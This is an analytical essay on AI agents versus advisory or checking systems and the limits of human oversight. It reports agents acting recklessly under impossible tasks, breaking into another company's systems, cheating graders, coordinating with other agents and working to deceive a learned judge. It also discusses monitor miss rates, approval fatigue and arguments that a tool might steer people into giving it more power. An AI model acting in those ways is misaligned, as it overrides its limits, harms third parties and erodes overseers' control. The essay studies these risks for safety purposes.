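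In July, Anthropic called the first three cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation after further experiments. Researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier part of the run. These copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. The researchers also reran the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more possible harm but usually kept going, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

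Anthropic now blames two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with other agents, hid what they had done or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. In that respect, these cases were narrower than the one at OpenAI.

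Recklessness seems to vary between models. In a simulated version of the first case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Their rate is therefore hard to interpret, because they might have stopped in some of those runs if the systems had been real.

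### Training or test conditions

Bengio attributes these failures to training, in which models first imitate text by people who were pursuing goals and then learn from rewards. After training, the system behaves as if the rewards were still coming. Access, information and staying in operation help with almost any task, so an agent tends to pursue them even if nobody asked it to. Researchers call these instrumental goals. Agents with overlapping goals also do better if they communicate. Bengio expects such behaviour to worsen as models become more capable, unless developers change their training principles.

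OpenAI's findings support much of this. Attempts to cheat and to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Training had rewarded some of these attempts, often when the intended tools were missing or broken. The agents' willingness to ruin their own chances for the group is harder to explain by reward-seeking alone. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating carried over from other training in which agents were meant to cooperate, which may also explain some of the self-sacrifice.

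Anthropic's findings give less support to a simple version of the theory. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some training runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Its newer models show less biased reasoning than older ones, and more training aimed at good behaviour reduced it further, so developers may be able to make progress without replacing their whole approach. However, this evidence covers only one fault at one company, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the fault was.

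Both companies also point out that they ran the tests without safeguards that protect their public products, to see the most the models could do. OpenAI describes the combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents as rare. In a test it designed after the incident, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

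The conditions probably explain much of how often agents behaved this way, but not why agents that met an obstacle broke into another company's computers instead of reporting that they were stuck. Impossible tasks are also common outside laboratories. For example, the bank might tell its agent to stop double payments that are caused by a fault in another bank's software. An honest agent would report the fault, while a reckless one might try to repair the other bank's software itself.

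### Which failures a checking system avoids

A checking system avoids compounding errors if its verdicts do not depend on one another. A model that scores payments for fraud with a 1% error rate misjudges one payment in 100 on average, and its other 99 scores are still good. An agent with the same error rate at each step fails at a 100-step job 63% of the time if any single error ruins the job.

A system that can only report a score cannot break into another company, whatever it learned in training. It also has less reason to keep trying when a case is hard. A system that scores payments, for example, will score a hard one poorly and move on to the next.

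A checking system can have the wrong specification just as easily as an agent can have the wrong goal. For example, ExploitGym was supposed to test whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, but OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag, so an agent could have passed without showing that skill. A learned judge that read the whole record might have noticed, but learned judges also make errors, and the agents were already working on ways to deceive one.

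The best-scoring of 500 repairs is likely to be worse than its score suggests, whether an agent or an engineer chooses it. A learned checker can also develop bad habits in training if developers reward it for pleasing people, so Scientist AI excludes such rewards.

Some of these faults are easier to limit when the checker accepts more than one kind of answer. Ye and colleagues, for example, let their agents respond honestly to an impossible task by accepting a proof that no program could meet the specification. The ExploitGym agents had no equivalent option. It is usually hard to prove that nobody can exploit a flaw, so offering one with the same certainty would be difficult, but a grader could at least give some credit for a well-argued report that a task is impossible.

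Agents have an advantage when a model of the world is wrong. Clark describes a test in which an agent has to measure how a material conducts heat, given a simulator and the results of one experiment. The agent may design four more experiments. In some versions the simulator leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample, and the agent has to discover the omission. At their default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable in those versions. A checker that relied on the same simulator and received no new measurements would keep accepting wrong answers, much as the proof checker would have accepted the certificate for the overheating computer room.

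## How well people oversee each design

If a checking system relies on a faulty simulator, a person who reads its reports may notice that they don't fit the facts. The case for such systems depends on readers catching these errors, because people are supposed to stay in control by deciding what to do with the reports. Someone who accepts every report has given up the decision almost as completely as someone who lets an agent act.

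Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. The habit may not be specific to advice from machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

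### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem of overseeing automated systems, mainly in industrial plants but with examples from aircraft. Designers who consider human operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they can't automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

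Taking over requires skills that fade without use. A practised operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, but one who has only been watching may overshoot and make it oscillate. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

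Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The system therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good way to judge those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

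That last argument applies to a learned judge or a predictor of harm, whose estimates no quick test can confirm, but not to systems whose answers are easy to check, such as the factors of RSA-896.

A system that gives advice instead of acting doesn't preserve its operator's skill either. Bainbridge noted that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and get no practice in working things out. Sánchez reports some recent evidence from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or season could explain the drop.

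Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the best automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely intervene. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly suggests that agents could leave some tasks to their users so that the users keep their skills.

### Breast screening with an AI instrument

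Breast screening resembles the monitoring Bainbridge described. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read every scan. Each reads hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and there are too few radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025).

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to standard screening by two radiologists or to screening with an AI program called Transpara. The program estimated the risk of cancer in each scan and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk.

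| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

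The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened while doing 44% fewer readings. The last three rows come from the trial's latest publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026).

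Cancers that appear between screenings are an important test because they include those that the radiologists missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was their aim, but did not show that AI reduces these cancers.

Of the 76 extra cancers that screening found with AI, 23 had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some cancers of this kind would never have caused harm, but finding them still raises the measured sensitivity. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of harmless cancers) or deaths from breast cancer. Even so, MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists can work well with an AI instrument. The trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

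### When the instrument is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 scans on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

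| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions that a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient depended on the ratings. Diagnostic Imaging adds that the radiologists never rated scans without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done alone.

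In a July 2026 study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 scans without a commercial AI tool and again with it six weeks later. On cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it, and eye-tracking cameras showed slightly less visual attention to those scans.

In this study, the tool's false alarms did less harm than its missing marks. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy scans it had wrongly marked when they used the tool, and 21% when they didn't. Each mark came with a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area that already worried them.

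These results are compatible with MASAI because AI errors are much rarer in ordinary screening. Suppose a tool misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity for those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the eye-tracking study. Overall sensitivity then falls by 3.2 points, which readers can offset by raising their sensitivity for the other 90% by 3.6 points. If the tool misses 30%, they have to raise their sensitivity for the rest by about 14 points. Readers can therefore rely too heavily on a good tool and still do better on average, but their performance will decline if the tool gets worse.

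People who rely on an AI system that checks or measures may not notice when it gets worse. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. The test showed that the program missed two thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. Doctors and nurses saw one alert at a time, so they couldn't calculate these rates. Somebody has to measure such a system's errors over thousands of cases, because reading its reports carefully doesn't show how often it is wrong.

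Another safeguard is to keep the human judgement separate from the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing that result, so a missing AI mark couldn't mislead them. If the AI's risk score was above a set limit, the scan went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. But this still requires two radiologists for every scan, so it gives up most of the time MASAI saved.

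### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the combination did worse.

| Comparison | Effect |
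|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – in tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |
| – where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better, was more accurate than the two together. The gain from working together on creation tasks could be due to chance, because few experiments covered them, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant.

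Two of the tasks show why it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone, the AI again 73%, and the combination 90%. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People who knew birds came close to that limit, probably because they could tell when to trust the AI. People who were poor at spotting fake reviews were probably also poor at spotting the AI's mistakes.

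In most of the decision tasks in these experiments, the AI gave a complete answer and a person then decided whether to accept it. This arrangement went badly, and advice-only designs usually rely on it. When people create something, such as a report, they can use the AI's routine passages and supply the ideas themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing decisions in a similar way, so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their average result was positive but could be due to chance. MASAI partly followed this approach, because the program decided how many radiologists would read each scan.

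The experiments measured performance on tasks that the researchers chose and scored, but a real decision may also depend on what the person wants. The results therefore do not show that people should let the better system decide. Where the law requires a human decision, the relevant comparison is between people with AI and people alone, and the AI helped.

Designers often add a confidence level or an explanation to make advice safer, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. Dratsch recommended showing the probability of each answer and teaching users how the system reasons, according to RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammography experiment.

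Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In the typical experiment, people handled about 30 cases in a single session and never found out which answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. When people received both explanations and feedback, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better one alone by 0.31. None of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

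If oversight depends mainly on feedback, advice will be easier to oversee in some jobs than in others. A weather forecaster knows by the next day whether it rained. A radiologist who clears a scan may not hear about a missed cancer for two years, or ever.

Evidence on newer models is thinner. Sánchez searched the medical literature in August 2026 and found only one randomised trial of whether a language model improves doctors' open-ended diagnoses. The trial tested GPT-4, and fifty doctors worked through written cases with or without it. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a separate trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given deliberately wrong advice on half their cases still reasoned less accurately than those who were not. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped.

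Sánchez suggests that a mark on a scan is easier to use well than a diagnosis. A radiologist can look at the marked area in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. As they overtake people at more tasks, more decisions will resemble the fake-review task and fewer will resemble the bird task.

### Approving each action

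Many agents ask for permission before taking a risky action. In principle this gives people more control than any other form of review, since no action on the list of risky ones happens without their agreement, but they approve almost every request. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

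Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue.

Anthropic also tried an automated check, a trained model that reviews each action in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total only to 943.

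Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because agents that don't stop to ask can work longer. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people may be more careful with their own files. But these reasons can't fully explain a gap this large.

The automated check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that an early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic gives the check the user's messages and the agent's actions but withholds the agent's explanations, so that they can't sway it towards a bad decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the check for critical systems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies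 Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automated permission systems missed some harmful actions when the user's request was ambiguous.

Approval requests can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

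Asking less often may therefore be safer. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, one of which is dangerous, and the user refuses a dangerous request 17% of the time if it is among the first 50 requests and 5% of the time if it comes later. If the agent asks about all 200, the user has an 8% chance of stopping the dangerous one. If a filter sends the user only the ten most suspicious actions, and these include the dangerous one 90% of the time, the chance rises to 15%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of a reviewer who gets tired, though it did not test real people. Even a 15% chance is low, so asking less often is not enough by itself.

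People pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Users see a plan once, and it describes the work in terms they can compare with what they wanted. But approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that experienced developers often treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

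### Reviewing finished work

People who review only an agent's result do one long review instead of hundreds of short ones, and they can choose when to do it. This works best when the result contains everything they need to check. A mathematician can judge a proof without knowing how the agent found it, but a bank that reads only the repaired payment program won't learn that the agent also copied customer records to another computer.

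Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not. This suggests that warnings alone won't solve the problem, but it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

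Code is hard to review. Wu and colleagues summarise earlier research in which reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes, and developers sometimes took passing tests as proof that an agent's unfamiliar code was correct. In another study, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers who let agents write the code become too unfamiliar with it to find even simple faults, much as Bainbridge's operators lost their working knowledge of the plant.

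AI can help reviewers find errors, at least in medicine. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of colonoscopies when AI marked suspicious spots, and in 40.4% without it. A program that marks a suspicious line of code might help similarly, because the reviewer can examine that line. A program that only declares the whole change safe would be more like a diagnosis, because it doesn't show the reviewer where to look. Even when a program marks specific lines, reviewers might look less carefully at the others, as the readers did with the cancers that the tool had missed.

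### Watching for alarms

People can also let an agent run and step in only when something looks wrong. Experienced users of Claude Code tend to move towards this approach, approving fewer individual steps than beginners but interrupting the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* (2026), which reports on Anthropic's usage data. The longest uninterrupted sessions last more than 40 minutes.

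Someone watching an agent has too much to look at, unlike Bainbridge's operators, who had too little. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. Software therefore does most of the monitoring, and people depend on its alarms.

When dangerous actions are rare, most alarms will be false even if the automated check is good. In Anthropic's tests, an early version of its check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous and the check caught 83% of dangerous actions, it would raise about 48 false alarms for every real one. People who had to answer every alarm would probably soon start dismissing them. Anthropic avoids much of this by sending the alarm back to the agent, which looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the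 user has to approve actions again.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice at the work they oversee. They also want agents to pause at important decisions in a way that makes the user think. They argue for these measures but do not test them. They warn that careless approvals could become training data and teach later agents that the approved actions were acceptable.

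The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported that agents had lightened their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Most said reliability would persuade them to give agents more freedom. More than half of their answers also included limits on what an agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo it. Being able to undo an action makes oversight easier because nobody has to spot the mistake in advance. If the bank held its agent's refunds for a day before sending the money, an employee could cancel a wrong one the next morning.

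## Whether a checking system stays one

The bank's one-day hold on refunds protects customers only as long as the bank keeps it. A manager who wants faster service could cut the hold to an hour and later drop it, without anyone changing the AI system. Engineers can similarly turn most systems that report into systems that act. Even a system that only reports can cause harm when people carry out a bad plan that looked good on the screen.

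### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Karnofsky's 2011 program scores every possible action and reports the best. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky objects that no real system could check every action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. On harder problems a planner has to come up with candidate plans itself, so what it finds depends on its search method as well as on the score. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that outdid them would have to do original research and write programs. It would be a powerful and complicated system even if it only printed a plan at the end.

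A printed plan can also be difficult to check. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could recommend moving a pawn, but the full reason for the move was a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that it says cures cancer, nobody can confirm the claim by reading the sequence, though a laboratory could test the protein. A plan to reorganise a country's electricity market could not be tested that way.

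The designers might respond by rewarding plans that people understand, but then the system would choose its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system does nothing but answer, saying that death is certain and near. The patient then dies by suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.

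Karnofsky answered in the comments with a procedure. The program computes a plan and prints it by a fixed method that pursues no goal, so the wording isn't chosen to influence the reader. Another fixed method answers questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" The program contains no code for carrying out the plan. People inspect the plan, adjust the program if the plan looks destructive, and carry out a good plan by other means. Karnofsky thought this would be safer and faster than trying to prove a system safe before running it.

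He had based the procedure on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIXI predicts only its own sensory input, using a vast mixture of programs that share no description of the world, so it has nothing readable to print. Answering the question about effects also depends on an unstated judgement about which effects matter. Suppose a plan frees up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. The system can't list every effect, because it would never finish, so it may leave this one out if it doesn't know people value music.

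Karnofsky replied that ordinary software has often overcome such problems. He gave the example of Google Maps, which doesn't think like a person but still shows users a readable map. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings for Netflix. It blended 107 algorithms, and any single recommendation was very hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good tools for understanding it, and they didn't discuss it further.

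Developers have since mostly worked as Karnofsky expected, by running systems and adjusting them. But his procedure depends on people understanding what they inspect, and by 2016 he had accepted that modern methods make this very hard. The procedure's final step is that once people trust the plans, "more automation may be called for", so under his own plan the tool could be a stage in building an agent. Claude Code has developed in much the same way. Its users approved nearly every request, and Anthropic then made an automated check the default.

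### A plan to give the tool more power

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that the tool itself might recommend this change. A good plan makes the best use of the owner's resources, and the AI system is one of them. If the bank asks a planner for the cheapest way to end double payments, the highest-scoring plan may be to give the planner control of the payment program. A human consultant might honestly recommend the same thing. Armstrong adds that the recommendation need not be explicit. A complicated plan could give the system control as a side effect, or a plan could leave people in the habit of following the system's advice.

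One commenter objected that a tool told to do something and stop would not create an agent that keeps acting. Armstrong replied that such an instruction stops the program after it has suggested a plan, but does not limit what the plan contains. Another commenter thought the danger begins when a system can model its own workings. This seems right, and many tools cannot do this. Google Maps, for example, cannot recommend giving Google Maps more power, because it searches only for routes.

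A system can make Armstrong's proposal without already being an agent. A planner needs only to count itself among the available resources, and it can do so without acting or caring whether anyone follows the plan. Armstrong also suggests that the tool might mislead people about its plan. There is a stronger case that such a tool would already be an agent, because it could gain from misleading people only if it cared whether they followed its advice.

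In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) explains how designers can avoid giving it that reason. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the client follows it, but there is only a 40% chance of that. Plan B is worth 6, with a 90% chance. An adviser rewarded for results expects 4 from A and 5.4 from B, so it recommends B, the worse plan. Or, if exaggerating A's merits would raise the chance of acceptance to 80%, it can do that and double its expected reward from A to 8. An adviser scored on what each plan is worth if followed gets 10 for A whatever the client does, so it gains nothing by persuading the client.

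The remedy has a similar purpose to LawZero's consequence invariance, but it doesn't remove Armstrong's problem. A plan to give the system more power may really have the highest value if people follow it, so it would still rank first, and people have to recognise it and refuse. Drexler also warns that companies compete for users, and the most popular adviser may be the one that flatters or misleads them.

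### From predictor to agent in a few lines

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort AI systems by how much of a program the model controls, and give a scrap of code for each level:

| Type of system | What the model decides | Example code |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` |
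| Router | Which path the program takes | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | `create_code(user_request); execute()` |

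The same model could be used in every row. The bank's fraud model is a simple processor when it prints a score, and it becomes a router when a script holds every payment scoring above 0.9.

A predictor that only reports probabilities takes a little more work to convert. A programmer writes a loop:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely the goal is if each action is taken.
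3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Observe the result, add it to the predictor's information and return to the first step.

Suppose the goal is a week without double payments. The predictor gives this a 30% chance if the bank restarts its servers, 80% if it releases the engineer's repair, and 99.9% if it stops sending payments altogether. The loop picks the action with the highest chance, so it stops all payments. The estimates may be unbiased, and the predictor has no preference among the three actions. The preference comes from the loop, whose author didn't specify that payments should continue.

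Tallinn pointed out in 2011 that anyone could give such a system a loop that carries out actions. LawZero's safety argument does not cover agents that developers build on top of its predictor. A guardrail could block harmful actions before the loop carries them out, but the programmer who writes the loop can omit the guardrail.

A short loop of code can turn a good enough predictor into an agent, so a decision not to build one is easy to reverse. The resulting agent won't necessarily be capable. The loop can choose only among the actions someone lists, and because it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick actions that the predictor overrates. Developers needed a great deal of reinforcement learning to get agents through long tasks.

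### Checkers that only accept or reject

A proof checker is much harder to turn into an agent because each verdict is only a yes or no. Picking one plan out of a million takes about 20 such answers even if every question halves the possibilities, and a checker that can test only complete plans may have to test nearly all of them. A program that calls a proof checker in a loop therefore searches blindly unless someone adds a component that proposes plans, and that component then supplies most of the intelligence.

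Yudkowsky's worry about the search for plans does not apply to a proof checker, because it invents nothing. His worry about explanations applies only in part, because users have to understand the specification but don't have to follow a proof that the checker has accepted. The checker also cannot make the recommendation Armstrong feared, that an AI system be given more power, but it would accept another system's plan to do this if the specification did not forbid it.

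The pressure to automate, however, affects every kind of checker. Test suites and proof checkers already run inside agents' loops and help train the agents. The proof checker that confirmed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result remained a checker throughout, but the system around it included 10,000 agents. The safety of one component is therefore weak evidence about what the whole system may do.

Learned judges are easier to repurpose. The bank can tell a language model to answer only "accept" or "reject", but the same model can write plans and code if given a new instruction. Nobody can turn a few hundred lines of proof-checking code into a planner by rewording a request. A judge of harm in the wider world also needs to know how actions lead to consequences, as a planner does, so the more kinds of harm it can recognise, the more useful it becomes to someone building an agent. A bank that wants to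 prevent this could use a small model trained only to judge, though such a model would notice less.

### Drexler's services

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, partly to challenge the idea that very powerful AI must take the form of one general agent. He expects many systems that each provide a limited service, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some of them develop new services, so the collection can learn to do almost anything. He calls this "comprehensive AI services". It includes agents as products with particular jobs.

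In an engineering project, for example, one system would discuss with the client what to build, and another would turn the conversation into technical requirements. Others would generate designs, simulate them and score them against those requirements, and people would choose from the results. No component has the task of improving itself or of bringing about some state of the world. The core is the loop of proposer and checker described earlier, with further systems around it.

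Drexler applies the same reasoning to the well-known worry that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Medical research consists of many smaller tasks that separate systems can do under human supervision. A researcher can ask for a better way to screen drugs without first writing down everything people value.

Drexler also lists ways this could go wrong. Services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and people may deliberately create systems that pursue open-ended goals such as making money. Interacting services might also begin to behave like an agent even though nobody designed them to, and Drexler sees "no bright line" between agents and other systems. For example, the bank could have separate services that detect double payments, write repairs, test them and release them. If each service automatically starts the next,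 together they do what the bank's agent did.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, agrees with Drexler that AI services will surpass people at many tasks before any single system surpasses them at everything. But Ngo expects the services to converge on something more like a single goal-directed agent than Drexler allows. If Ngo is right, Drexler's account might describe the early years of AI well but not the most dangerous period.

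*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* notes that Drexler's report appeared two months before GPT-2 and does not cover foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and adapt to many uses. The paper still credits Drexler with predicting millions of AI systems instead of a single huge one, and suggests that foundation models may be easier to control because few organisations can develop them.

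I would put more weight on what foundation models do to the boundaries between services.

 

In Drexler's account, a translation service is safe partly because it can only translate. When one general model does the translating, testing and releasing, only its instructions and permissions separate those jobs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face each had a limited task too, but they found a way to exchange messages. They were agents from the start, so the case does not directly test Drexler's model, but it suggests that limiting each system's task is weak protection if the systems can communicate freely.

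### Proposals to limit autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, who all worked at Hugging Face, argued that developers should not build the systems in the last row of their table, which write and run their own code. In the earlier rows, developers decide which functions a system has, so they can prevent it from contacting outsiders by not giving it a function for that. A system that writes and runs its own code can create the missing function. The paper reviews values such as privacy, security and accuracy, and concludes that the risks to people grow as they give up control. It recommends systems that keep some human control and that people can reliably override.

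Its historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. The warning computers could report an attack but not respond to it, so people had time to make that comparison.

The paper's line is difficult to apply to current products. Coding agents write and run new code, which would put them in the last row. But the paper's written definition covers only systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent in a sealed environment might be acceptable. That depends on the seal holding, and it failed in OpenAI's tests. The paper also found no clear benefit in full autonomy. Claude's work on the software that factored RSA-896 shows that letting a model write code can be very useful, but it is not evidence for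 removing the constraints.

According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, told a conference in Lisbon that "tool AI" could bring great benefits as long as nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is smarter than people and can do virtually all tasks. He called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". In a post quoted by the Future of Life Institute, he replied to the worry that a rival country would build it anyway by saying that AGI would be so uncontrollable that China would not want it either.

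Unlike Mitchell and colleagues' limit, this one would rule out a very capable general model even if the model only answered questions, but allow a narrow agent that trades shares without supervision. It does address how easily a loop can be added to a predictor, because a weak predictor makes a weak agent. But it would also rule out the general models that now find proofs and write software for people to check.

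Feng and colleagues describe autonomy as a design choice, which is true of any single product. It is less certain that companies will keep choosing to limit autonomy, because customers value finished work so much.

Some writers on AI safety go further and argue that competition forces people to let AI systems make more decisions. An army that gives AI systems slightly more of its decisions can react sooner, so its rivals must be ready to do the same. This reasoning also applies to defence against a hostile agent, since defenders who wait for human approval may respond too late.

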